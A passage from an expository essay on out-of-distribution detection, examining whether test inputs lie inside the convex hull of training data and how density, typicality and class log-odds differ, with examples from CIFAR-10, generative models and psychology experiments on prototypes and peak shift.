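*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) measured how far test images fall outside the training hull by finding the nearest point of the hull to each image. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images, every test image was outside the hull in pixel space. The distances ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, averaging 10%. Every test image was also outside the hull in the 64-dimensional feature space of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

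These distances are too large to dismiss as noise, since moving a photograph to the nearest point of the hull visibly changed the object in it. But the test images were much closer to the hull than to the nearest training image, because a weighted average of several images can match a new one better than any single image can. In one case, the nearest point was a blend of 26 training images. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values at random across all the images, the test images were still outside the hull but orders of magnitude further away. Real test images are therefore related to the training set in a way that the hull test cannot detect, since it puts both real and shuffled images outside the hull.

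Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes two kinds of extrapolation. In moderate extrapolation, an input lies outside the hull, perhaps by some fraction of the hull's diameter, but within the scope of what the model has learned. The other kind goes beyond that scope, as when someone asks a model trained on shoes to find tumours in liver scans. Most researchers use "OOD detection" to mean detecting only this second kind.

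This fits the results well but does not provide a test. Yousefzadeh acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly where the scope ends, since changing the background behind a cat or moving the cat across the picture can move the image a long way in pixel space. The hull test uses only an image's coordinates, not the content that scope depends on.

A classifier that gets these images right must have useful decision boundaries outside the hull. Yousefzadeh (2022) argues in a follow-up, *Over-parameterization*, that this requires more parameters than fitting the training data does. If a polynomial of the lowest possible degree separates two sets of points, changing its shape outside their hull while keeping it nearly the same inside requires a higher degree. The extra parameters allow many different extensions, and the training method determines which one the model learns. This is the freedom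 King and Zeng called model dependence, but here it affects nearly every test image.

### The ellipsoid has a milder version of the problem

Symmetry also limits the false-alarm rate of the smallest enclosing ellipsoid. A fresh point is outside exactly when removing it from the full set of N + 1 points would change the ellipsoid. At most d(d + 3)/2 points can have this property, because no more than that are needed to fix the ellipsoid's position and shape. So for independent draws from any distribution:

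P(new input is outside) ≤ d(d + 3) / [2(N + 1)]

With 200 training points in two dimensions, this rate is at most 5/201, or about 2.5%. In 512 dimensions, 13 million points would bring it down to about 1%, whereas the hull would need about 10¹¹¹ points for a Gaussian distribution.

Many classifiers have only a few thousand training examples per class, however, and the bound is then no help. A calculation with ordinary Mahalanobis distance shows what goes wrong. Suppose a developer has 1,000 Gaussian points in 512 dimensions and estimates their mean and covariance. The squared distances D² of the N training points always add up to (N − 1)d, so their average is about 511. For a fresh point from the same distribution, the average is:

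d × (N + 1)/N × (N − 1)/(N − d − 2) ≈ 1,053

If the developer knew the true mean and covariance, the average for fresh points would be 512. But the covariance is estimated from the training points, so it is too narrow in directions where those points happened to vary little, and fresh points look unusually far away in those directions.

No training point can have a D² above (N − 1)²/N, which is 998, so even the average fresh point is further out than any training point. The leverage rule, which sets its limit at the largest training value, would therefore reject almost every fresh point.

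Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, found this gap both in simulations and in the features of a trained network. They simulated 5,000 training points in 2,000 dimensions, roughly matching one CIFAR-10 class in the feature space of ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet18. They produced OOD points by shifting the centre of the distribution by eight standard deviations. The distances of the OOD points overlapped almost completely with those of ordinary test points, and both groups were clearly further out than the training data. With 50,000 training points, the gap between training and test data shrank and the OOD points became easier to distinguish. A shift of 32 standard deviations was detectable despite errors in the estimated covariance.

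A common remedy is to estimate one covariance from all the classes together, which provides more data. Another is to ignore correlations between features and estimate only their variances. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these options on several image collections, and none was best on all of them.

Developers can at least limit the false alarms by setting the threshold on held-out data, meaning examples not used to estimate the mean and covariance. If they choose the distance that 95% of held-out examples fall within, about 5% of ordinary inputs will exceed it. Doing so doesn't recover the information lost to estimation error, so small shifts remain hard to detect.

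### Whether networks interpolate or extrapolate

Balestriero and colleagues wanted to correct a widespread belief that networks work well because they interpolate. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts their mathematics but argues that they looked at the wrong space. A layer with 128 features may encode only a few underlying variables, just as the two coordinates of a point on a circle encode one angle. A hull drawn in terms of those variables could contain most test points.

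To recover the variables, Bonnasse-Gahot trained autoencoders to compress the 128 features of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the classifiers used the reconstructed features, four to eight numbers were enough to keep their accuracy almost unchanged, and better classifiers needed fewer. In these compressed spaces, the training hull contained most of the test images.

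This shows that the features have a simple structure, but it doesn't make the hull a better test. Compression reduces the number of dimensions, so more points would fall inside the hull anyway. When Bonnasse-Gahot used 16 numbers instead of eight or fewer, with the same classifier and images, only about half of the test images fell inside.

An autoencoder can also bend and fold the space, which doesn't preserve hulls. Balestriero and colleagues illustrated this problem with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others. They plotted the corners in two dimensions with eight popular methods, and in every plot many corners appeared to lie inside the hull of the others.

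The choice of space also matters because the classifier's last layer is linear in the original features. In that space, the log-odds of any point inside the hull are a weighted average of the training points' log-odds, so they can't fall outside the range of those values. The log-odds of a point inside the hull of the compressed space may fall outside that range.

The two papers essentially agree that test images are outside the hull in the feature space and mostly inside it in a suitable compressed space. The blog post on the simulations quotes David Hume on long disputes in which the parties attach different ideas to the same words, and suggests that this debate is one of them.

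The confusion continues in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026), which argues that networks interpolate within the training domain and know nothing outside the support of the data. It cites the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, but not beyond it. That region need not be the hull and could be the set of all possible images. If "outside the training domain" means outside the hull, the argument also conflicts with ordinary test results. The ResNet-101 that Maciejewski and colleagues trained classified 94.75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although Yousefzadeh found that all the test images lie outside the pixel hull. If the phrase means outside the support, the argument may be right, but it does not apply to these images, which come from the same source as the training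 data.

### Distance instead of membership

Even if nearly every input is outside the hull, its distance from the hull may still be informative. Bonnasse-Gahot tested a related idea in the 16-dimensional compressed space, where roughly half of the test images were inside the hull. A statistical model used hull membership and distance to the nearest training example to predict whether the classifier would be right. Distance mattered more in most cases. Images far from any training example were more often misclassified, even inside the hull, while those just outside the hull but close to a training example were usually classified correctly. The effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and collections.

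Bonnasse-Gahot takes this as support for what the AI researcher François Chollet calls local generalization, in which a network's performance declines gradually with distance from the training data instead of dropping at a boundary. The test sets came from the same source as the training data, so the evidence doesn't show how the classifiers would perform on shifted inputs.

An image's distance from the hull can also be useful. Yousefzadeh's shuffled images and the real ones were all outside the hull, but their distances from it distinguished the two groups. In earlier work, Yousefzadeh and Huang described each MNIST test image with 100 numbers and measured its distance to a separate hull for each digit. Those distances alone predicted the correct digit for more than 98.5% of the test images.

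In high dimensions, a nonzero distance from the hull doesn't show that an input is unusual. In Yousefzadeh's CIFAR-10 experiment, the average test image lay outside the hull by 10% of the hull's diameter. A developer should therefore compare a new input's distance with the distances of held-out examples. This corrects the false-alarm rate, but distance ignores direction, so the test still gives similar results for the outward and sideways inputs in the running example.

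## What it means for an input to be typical

The outward and sideways inputs are equally far from the training data, but the outward input is a much clearer case of class A. Whether it is also more typical depends on what "typical" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses. A typical input may be one where the probability density is high. It may belong to the typical set, the region where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. It may be class-typical, meaning that it strongly shows the features that distinguish its class from the alternatives, so its true log-odds are large. Or it may be an input that people judge to be a good example of the class.

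An unseen input can be more typical than every training example in any of these senses except membership of the typical set, which an input either has or lacks. An input that is more typical in one sense may not be in another.

### The densest point is not a typical sample

For a Gaussian with centre μ and variance 1 in each of d directions, as in the running example, the log-density log p(x) is a constant minus ½‖x − μ‖². The density is highest at the centre, so an unseen input there has a higher density than every training point. The margin is small in the running example because the nearest of the 100 class A points is typically within 0.15 of the centre, where the density is only about 1% lower.

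A sample from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian has a squared distance from the centre of about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Its distance is therefore about √512, or 22.6, and 95% of samples lie between 21.2 and 24.0 from the centre. The density at the centre is e^256, or about 10¹¹¹, times the density at a distance of 22.6, yet no data set of realistic size would contain a point near the centre.

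The reason is that there is so little space near the centre. A thin shell of radius r has a volume proportional to r^(d−1), so the chance that a sample falls at distance r is proportional to:

r^(d−1) × e^(−r²/2)

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the most likely distance of a sample from the mean is √(d−1), which is about 22.6 when d = 512. Halving that distance raises the density by a factor of about 10⁸³ but shrinks the volume of a thin shell at that distance by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁴, so samples almost never fall there.

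A biased coin behaves the same way. If it lands heads three times out of four, the most probable sequence of 16 tosses is 16 heads, with a probability of 1%. Any particular sequence of 12 heads and 4 tails has a probability of 0.012%, but there are 1,820 such sequences, so exactly 12 heads turn up 22.5% of the time.

The typical set makes this idea exact. Let H be the distribution's entropy, which is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. An input belongs to the typical set if its own value is within a chosen tolerance ε of that average:

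|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the Gaussian above, this becomes ½ |‖x − μ‖² − d| ≤ ε, which describes a shell of radius about √d. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never look like it. An input can therefore be atypical because its density is higher than that of any training example.

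An input can lie in the shell without being ordinary. In 512 dimensions, the vector whose coordinates all equal 1 has a squared length of exactly 512, so it passes the test for a standard Gaussian, even though no real sample would have 512 identical coordinates.

The running example shows that we learn little about an input's class from whether it lies in the shell. Suppose we add 510 features that follow a standard Gaussian in both classes and so carry no information about class. An outward input with x₁ = 7, x₂ = 0 and ordinary random values for the new features has an average squared distance of 526 from the centre of class A. The average for ordinary members of the class is 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so the outward input usually falls inside the typical set. Its log-odds are still 42, compared with about 33 for the most extreme training point. If the new features are all exactly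 zero instead, the log-odds are also 42, but the squared distance is only 16 and the input is far outside the typical set because its density is too high.

### House numbers with a higher likelihood than photographs

Generative models made density and typicality a practical issue. These models learn the distribution of the training data and can produce new samples from it. Many can also compute a density for any input, called the input's likelihood. An obvious way to detect OOD inputs is to flag those with a low likelihood.

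Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can assign higher likelihoods to images from a different dataset than to images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in density.

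Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods, and a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10's photographs.

The house numbers, like the grey image, might lie outside the model's typical set, with a high density but in a region so small that the model almost never produces anything from it. This would fit the fact that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never looked like house numbers. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is too low or too high.

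Their test averages −log p(x) over a batch of images and measures how far the result is from the training-set average, which estimates the entropy. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out data and choosing the value that 99% of those batches stayed below. The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged with Glow as the model.

| Training data | OOD data | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
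|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test wrongly flagged no more than 2% of ordinary batches in these experiments. It fails when the two sets of likelihoods overlap. With a model trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was, so no threshold could have separated them.

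These results support checking for unusually high likelihoods, but they don't show that the typical set is the right explanation. A standard t-test for a difference in average likelihood did slightly better in the first row of the table, flagging 44% of pairs of house numbers, and almost as well in the other rows. Glow converts each image into a vector that should follow a standard Gaussian, so Nalisnick and colleagues also measured each vector's distance from the shell of radius √d. This more direct check did much worse, and with the CIFAR-10 model it flagged none of the SVHN batches at any of the three sizes. They suggest that Glow's vectors may not be Gaussian.

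Single images are harder still, and a classifier usually has to judge one input at a time. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) repeated the comparison with a more recent kind of generative model. It reports AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, low likelihood scored 0.105 and the typicality test scored 0.790. For CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces, the typicality test scored 0.421, which is worse than guessing. It rated CIFAR-10's own photographs with plain backgrounds as the most unfamiliar, because their simplicity gives them unusually high likelihoods.

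### Whether the typical set is the right explanation

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the models are wrong to assign high likelihoods to house numbers. If those likelihoods were correct, CIFAR-10's source could produce house numbers, though only very rarely. They find this implausible and think the true density of such images is zero.

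A model can assign more probability to impossible images than to real ones while fitting the training data almost perfectly. For example, suppose a source produces a million different images with equal probability and never produces 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of the total probability onto those 10,000 images, each has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the model gives any real image. Yet the average log-likelihood of real images falls only from −13.816 to −13.826, and 99% of the model's samples are still real images. With 100 impossible images instead of 10,000, moving just 0.01% of the probability is enough.

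Glow's failure to generate house numbers therefore fits both explanations, because in either case the region that house numbers occupy has almost no total probability under the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that CIFAR-10's source could never produce a house number, and acknowledge that this is untestable. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also considers both explanations, and notes that some models give such images lower likelihoods, although the densities these models assign to OOD inputs can be inaccurate.

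Zhang and colleagues' other objection applies even to a perfect model. The case for the typical set is that it is small and contains nearly all the probability, but other sets share these properties. With the biased coin, replacing one sequence of 12 heads and 4 tails in the typical set with the sequence of 16 heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. So these properties alone don't justify calling 16 heads OOD.

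Li and colleagues argue that typicality has much the same problems as density, because neither has to reflect the differences a user cares about. If the dogs in a dataset belong to far more breeds than the cats, a model that tracks the frequency of each breed could rate every dog as 100 times more OOD than every cat. This wouldn't help someone trying to detect animals that are neither cats nor dogs.

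### Density depends on the coordinates, but log-odds do not

There is a further difficulty with density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it depends on how one chooses to describe the data. If an invertible function f converts x into new coordinates, the density becomes:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |J(x)|

Here J(x) is the determinant of f's matrix of derivatives, which measures how much f stretches space near x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it, even though each point still describes the same object.

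For instance, a feature that follows a standard Gaussian can be converted by replacing each value with the share of the distribution below it. A value of 0 becomes 0.5 and a value of 4 becomes 0.99997. The new feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere in that range. An input four standard deviations from the mean now has the same density as the mean. The typicality test also accepts every input, because every value of −log p(x) equals the entropy. Le Lan and Dinh show that a similar conversion exists in any number of dimensions under weak assumptions. They conclude that anyone who uses density to find anomalies should state and justify the choice of coordinates.

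Zhang and colleagues reply that an input the source could never produce is impossible in every coordinate system. That is true, but it can't be used to rank inputs that are only rare. In the running example, every input has positive density.

Class-typicality avoids the problem because it compares two densities at the same point. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds for A are log [p_A(x) / p_B(x)]. Changing coordinates divides both densities by the same |J(x)|, which cancels, so the true log-odds for the outward input remain 42 however the features are stretched or bent.

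The log-odds depend on which other classes are possible. Suppose the running example had a third class, C, centred at (9,0) with the same variance. The outward input would be 2 units from the centre of C and 4 from the centre of A, so the log-odds of C over A would be 6, or odds of about 400 to 1. An input can therefore be an extremely clear case of A rather than B and still be a poor case of A when there are other classes.

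### Prototypes and averages

Psychologists have long studied which members of a category people recognise most easily. One well-known result is evidence that central members are easier to recognise. In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, Posner and Keele (1968) created prototypes by placing nine dots in a grid, then made distorted versions by moving the dots. Participants learned to sort the distortions into categories without seeing the prototypes. Earlier studies had already shown that people can learn such categories, according to the part of the abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools.

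Posner and Keele also compared the unseen prototypes with new distortions from the same categories, and participants classified the prototypes more easily. So a new input can be easier to classify than other members of its class because it is close to their average.

The prototype is in the middle of the patterns that the distortion process produces, so this result does not involve extrapolation in the ordinary sense. But the prototype would almost certainly still fail the hull test, because nine dots have 18 coordinates and participants learned only four distortions of each prototype, which makes the hull flat.

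### Pigeons that prefer a colour beyond the trained one

An average cannot explain what happens when animals learn to tell two similar things apart. Hanson (1959), in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization*, rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometre light. Some of the birds also saw an unrewarded light with a longer wavelength, such as 560. Hanson then stopped the rewards and showed the birds a range of colours. Birds trained only on the rewarded light pecked most at 550, but those that had learned to distinguish the two lights pecked most at around 540, a colour they had never been trained on and one farther from the unrewarded light than 550 was.

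This effect is called peak shift. Stevenson (1966) also found it in pigeons that had learned not to respond to a light of 574 nanometres. They responded most often to 538 and 544 nanometres instead of the rewarded 550.

The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed a theory in the 1930s that predicts such a shift. It has three steps:

1. Rewarding one colour creates a tendency to respond to it, which spreads to similar colours and weakens with distance.
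2. Withholding the reward from another colour creates a tendency not to respond, which spreads in the same way.
3. The animal's response to any colour depends on the first tendency minus the second.

To see why the peak moves, suppose both tendencies follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 nanometres. The tendency to respond is centred at 550 nanometres with a height of 100, and the tendency not to respond is centred at 560 nanometres with a height of 75. These figures are illustrative, not taken from Hanson's data.

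| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to respond | Tendency not to respond | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 32 | 10 | 22 | 3.2 |
| 540 | 88 | 45 | 43 | 1.9 |
| 550 | 100 | 66 | 34 | 1.5 |
| 560 | 88 | 75 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 580 | 32 | 45 | −13 | 0.7 |

Going from 550 to 540 reduces the tendency to respond by 12 points and the tendency not to respond by 21. The difference therefore peaks near 540, even though no training took place there. Behaviorist Book Club reproduces the abstract of a review that counts Hanson's result among the successful predictions of this line of theory.

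The theory doesn't explain why, in Hanson's experiment, birds that saw both lights pecked considerably more around their preferred colour than birds that saw only the rewarded one. Subtracting one tendency from the other can only lower the response, so under the theory they should have pecked less at every colour.

The last two columns also show how peak shift differs from class-typicality. The difference peaks just beyond the rewarded colour and then falls, because the tendency to respond fades as colours become less familiar. The ratio keeps rising towards shorter wavelengths, much as the log-odds in the running example keep rising with x₁. A pigeon's response therefore depends on both the contrast between the two lights and similarity to the rewarded one, whereas log-odds measure only the contrast. Peak shift shows that an animal can prefer an input outside its training range, but not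 that the preference continues indefinitely.

### Caricatures, ideals and contrast

People show a similar preference for exaggeration. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, used a computer program that compares a line drawing of a face with an average face and enlarges the differences. With k for the amount of exaggeration:

caricature = average + (1 + k) × (face − average)

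Participants identified caricatures of people they knew faster than accurate drawings, and accurate drawings faster than ones that reduced a face's differences from an average face. The drawing they rated the best likeness was exaggerated by about 16%.

In the running example, the average of both classes is (0,0) and the centre of class A is (3,0). A 16% exaggeration would move the centre to (3.48,0). The outward input, at (7,0), is a 133% exaggeration, so the ratings give no reason to think that people would consider it the best likeness, even if they could identify it quickly.

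For some categories, the best example is at an extreme. *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories* (Barsalou, 1985) compared ordinary categories, such as fruit, with categories that serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. Items in ordinary categories tended to receive higher typicality ratings when they resembled the other members, while in goal-based categories closeness to an ideal mattered instead. The ideal diet food has no calories, so a new food with fewer calories than any known one would be a better example than all of them.

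*Isolated and Interrelated Concepts* (Goldstone, 1996) helps explain when people favour a category's average, or prototype, and when they favour an exaggerated version, or caricature. Participants who formed an image of each category tended to classify its prototype better than its caricature. Those who looked for features that distinguished the categories classified the caricature better and made little use of other features. Participants were also more likely to learn in the first way when the categories rarely alternated during training. A classifier learns by distinguishing classes, so it is more like the second group.

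Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, connect this research with the convex hull. They cite work by Silliman and Kurtz on contrastive learning, which suggests that people represent categories by ideals or extreme points because these help tell the categories apart. Yousefzadeh and Mollick point out that adding these points to the observed examples enlarges the examples' convex hull. A learner that adds them is in effect prepared for clearer cases than any it has seen.

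They also report that replacing each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point in the training hull reduced an image classifier's accuracy from above 90% to 33%. The replacements often looked so vague that a person would struggle to classify them too. The part of an image that puts it outside the hull can therefore include what identifies its class. But the nearest point is a blend of training images, and blending also removes detail, so the experiment doesn't show that images further outside the hull would be easier to classify.

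### The running example under each notion

The table compares the three test inputs under each sense of "typical". It uses the combined density of both classes and a typical set that contains 95% of samples. The last two rows show what Goldstone's results would suggest and were not measured.

| Sense of "typical" | Outward (7,0) | Sideways (3,4) | Midpoint (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, relative to the centre of A | 1/3,000 | 1/3,000 | 1/45 |
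| Typical set, two features | outside | outside | outside |
| Typical set, with 510 irrelevant features added | usually inside | usually inside | usually inside |
| True log-odds for A | 42, above all training points | 18, the same as the centre of A | 0, undecided |
| Human judgement, classes learned by contrast | better than the centre of A, unless too extreme | about as good as the centre of A | poor |
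| Human judgement, each class learned separately | worse than the centre of A | worse than the centre of A | poor |

The midpoint is the least unusual of the three inputs by density, although it is the only one whose class is uncertain. The typical set does not distinguish between them, and a person's judgement depends on how they learned the classes. Only the log-odds directly measure how clearly an input belongs to A rather than B.

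From here on, "typical" on its own means class-typical. An input is more typical than the training data if its true log-odds for its class are larger than those of every training example. The definition uses true log-odds because a classifier can compute large log-odds for an input whose true log-odds are not large.

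## How an input can lie outside the training data and be a clearer case than all of it

In the running example, the outward input is a clearer case of class A than any training point, and it is also outside the hull. If a classifier has two classes and its log-odds are linear in the features, every input that is a clearer case than all the training data lies outside the hull, so the hull test rejects it.

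### Record log-odds and the hull

Write the log-odds for A as g(x) = a · x + b, where a is a direction in feature space and b is a constant. Any point x in the hull is a weighted average of the training points, λ₁t₁ + … + λₙtₙ. Because g is linear, its value at x is the same weighted average of its values at the training points:

g(x) = λ₁g(t₁) + … + λₙg(tₙ) ≤ the largest g(tᵢ)

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so g reaches its maximum over the hull at a training point. An input with larger log-odds than every training point, such as the outward input, therefore lies outside the hull.

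The proof holds for any number of features or training points, so more data only raises the value an input must exceed to be a clearer case than every training point. With a million points from class A, the largest x₁ is typically about 7.8. The outward input is then inside the hull, but (9,0) is outside it and is a clearer case than any of the million points.

The proof depends on the shape of g. It still works if g, the log-odds, is convex (curves upwards), because g(x) is then at most the weighted average of its values at the training points. If g curves downwards, it can be larger in the middle of the hull than at any training point. g must also be the true log-odds, not just the classifier's, to support a claim about how clear an input really is.

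### The ellipsoid allows larger log-odds

The smallest enclosing ellipsoid has a similar limit. As before, c is its centre and M is the matrix that sets its shape and size. The largest value of a · x in the ellipsoid, called its support function, is:

h(a) = a · c + √(aᵀM⁻¹a)

To derive this, let y = M^½(x − c), which has length at most 1 for any x in the ellipsoid. Then a · (x − c) equals (M^−½a) · y. This product is largest when y has length 1 and points in the same direction as M^−½a. It then equals the length of M^−½a, which is the square root in the formula. An input x is outside the ellipsoid if a · x exceeds h(a).

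Since the ellipsoid contains the hull, this limit is at least as high as the highest log-odds among the training points. For the earlier training points (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6), suppose the log-odds are u + v. The highest value among the training points is then 6, and the ellipse's limit is 8. The input (4,3) has log-odds of 7, so it is a clearer case than every training point, and it lies outside the hull but inside the ellipse. The input (5,5), with log-odds of 10, lies outside both.

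By John's theorem, the ellipsoid's limit in d dimensions can exceed the log-odds at its centre by at most d times as much as the training record does. In the triangle, the log-odds at the centre are 4, the ellipse's limit is 4 higher, and the training record is 2 higher. In 512 dimensions, an ellipsoid could accept some inputs far clearer than any training example. In the running example, the ellipse usually allows log-odds of no more than about 36, so it rejects the outward input.

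### Records in directions that the classifier ignores

An input outside the hull is not necessarily a clear case. It is further out than every training point in some direction, but that direction may be irrelevant to its class. The sideways input has a more extreme value of x₂ than any training point, yet its log-odds are 18, the same as at the centre of class A.

In high dimensions, most new inputs lie outside the hull of the training data, but few are clearer than every training example. Adding 510 irrelevant features to the running example brings the total to 512, and a new point from class A then almost certainly lies outside the hull. If that point and the 100 class A training points are ranked by log-odds, the new point is equally likely to hold any rank, so its chance of ranking highest is 1/101. About 99% of the ordinary class A inputs that the hull test rejects are therefore no clearer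 than the clearest training example.

With K classes, the log-odds depend on the features only through the differences between the K weight vectors, which span at most K − 1 dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and 64 features therefore uses at most nine of the 64 dimensions. An input can move along the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 55, to a point far outside the hull without any change in its class probabilities.

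Inputs can also be unfamiliar for different reasons. One input may show a known feature more strongly than any training example, as the outward input does. Another may contain nothing the network can use, such as a picture of random noise. A third may fall between groups of training examples, like the midpoint. A network might treat the stronger feature much as it treats the nearest training examples in that direction, and make a default prediction when it finds nothing usable. The hull test gives the same result for the first two inputs if both lie outside the hull, and it doesn't flag the midpoint, which lies inside the pooled hull.

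### With three classes, the clearest case can be inside

The proof compares class A with one rival. With several rivals, let l(j) be the log-odds for A against rival j. The softmax probability of A is:

p(A) = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−l(j))]

One close rival class is enough to keep this probability low. Suppose class A is zebras and the rivals are horses and tigers. One training photograph shows little more than stripes, which rule out a horse but could easily belong to a tiger. Another shows a zebra in shadow, with an outline that rules out a tiger but could easily be a horse's.

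| Point in feature space | Log-odds against horse | Log-odds against tiger | Probability of zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Outline only | 0.1 | 10 | 0.52 |
| Midpoint of the two | 5.05 | 5.05 | 0.99 |

The midpoint is in the hull, but it is a much clearer zebra than either photograph. Its log-odds for zebra against both rivals together are about 4.4, compared with 0.1 for each photograph. These combined log-odds equal −log Σ exp(−l(j)), which is concave, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

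The proof still applies to each rival class separately. If an input's log-odds for its class over horses are higher than those of every training point, the input is outside the hull. But an input can still be the clearest case overall even if, for each rival class, some training point has log-odds at least as high. With three or more classes, the hull therefore contains some of the inputs that are more typical than the training data and excludes others.

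### The result does not carry over to pixels

The hull in this result is the hull of the feature vectors. The log-odds are generally not linear in the pixel values, because the layers before the last one are nonlinear. Suppose an input is a single number s, and the network computes one feature from it, exp(−s²/2). Training inputs at s = −1 and s = 1 both have a feature value of 0.61. The input s = 0 is inside their hull in the original space, but its feature value is 1, which is outside the hull of their feature values. If the log-odds increase with the feature, s = 0 is a clearer case than either training input.

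Bonnasse-Gahot illustrates the same effect with two model neurons that each respond most strongly to a preferred value of a stimulus. Every stimulus between two training stimuli produces a pair of responses outside the hull of the training responses. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) reports that a straight path in pixel space between two images becomes highly curved when mapped to a real network's 64 features. So an image's position relative to the pixel hull does not determine whether its log-odds are more extreme than those of every training image.

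### Whether the confidence is deserved

The outward input's high log-odds are correct in the running example because the classes are Gaussian with equal spread. Other distributions can give very different true log-odds at the same point. We can show this in one dimension by dropping the second coordinate and keeping the class centres at x = 3 and x = −3.

With equal Gaussian spreads, the true log-odds for A are 6x, as before. If class B has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, they become:

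g(x) = −½(x − 3)² + (x + 3)²/18 + log 3

The third case uses Cauchy distributions, which look roughly bell-shaped in the middle but have far heavier tails, so very distant points are much more common. The log-odds are then:

g(x) = log {[1 + (x + 3)²] / [1 + (x − 3)²]}

| Input | Equal Gaussian spreads | Class B three times as wide | Cauchy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 18 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| x = 7 | 42 | −1.3 | 1.8 |
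| x = 1,000 | 6,000 | about −441,000 | 0.01 |
| Correct answer at x = 1,000 | A | B | close to a coin toss |

With 100 training points per class, x = 1,000 is outside the hull in all three cases, except in about 6% of training sets with Cauchy tails. The hull test therefore gives the same result whether the correct answer is certainly A, certainly B or nearly undecided. The input x = 7 is usually outside the hull in both Gaussian cases, but with Cauchy tails it is almost always inside, because the largest of the 100 class A points is typically near 49.

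When class B is wider than class A, the log-odds in favour of A bend downwards. They peak at about 3.3 at x = 3.75, which is inside the hull, and B becomes the more likely class beyond x = 6.5. Like the pigeons' responses in peak shift, the log-odds are highest slightly beyond the centre of A, on the side away from B. Past that peak, moving further from B makes an input a less clear case of A.

With Cauchy tails, the three-unit offset of each centre hardly matters at a distance of 1,000, so the two densities are almost equal. If B's Cauchy distribution were twice as wide as A's, the log-odds for A would approach about −0.7 far out on both sides, where the answer would depend only on the spread of each class.

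The Cauchy case is an example of a more general result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare, very large observations. *Cross-validation on Extreme Regions* (2022) shows that if each class's tail probability falls roughly as a power of distance, the best classifier in the limit is constant along each ray from the origin, so only an input's direction matters. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) describes how to train such a classifier using only the directions of the training points that are furthest out. This classifier would not become more confident as an input moved further along the same ray, whereas one based on equal Gaussian spreads would do so indefinitely.

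Good overall accuracy doesn't show which rule is right. *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications* (2021) points out that a classifier that performs well overall may not perform well where training points are scarce or outside their convex hull.

### Why the training data do not settle the answer

A developer could notice some of these differences in the training data. Class B's wider spread would be obvious from 100 points, and Cauchy samples contain extreme outliers. But a smaller change in the tails can be undetectable in the training data and still change the answer at x = 7.

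Suppose that each class follows its original Gaussian distribution, except that one point in 10,000 comes from a Cauchy distribution with the same centre. A training set of 200 points has about a 2% chance of containing any of these. The true log-odds barely change in the region between the classes, but they are only about 13 at x = 3, 6 at x = 7 and 1.2 at x = 10. The input at x = 7 is now a less clear case of A than the class centre is. Yet no test based on the 200 training points could guarantee more than about a 51% chance of correctly telling whether they came from the original distributions or the modified ones, whichever is true.

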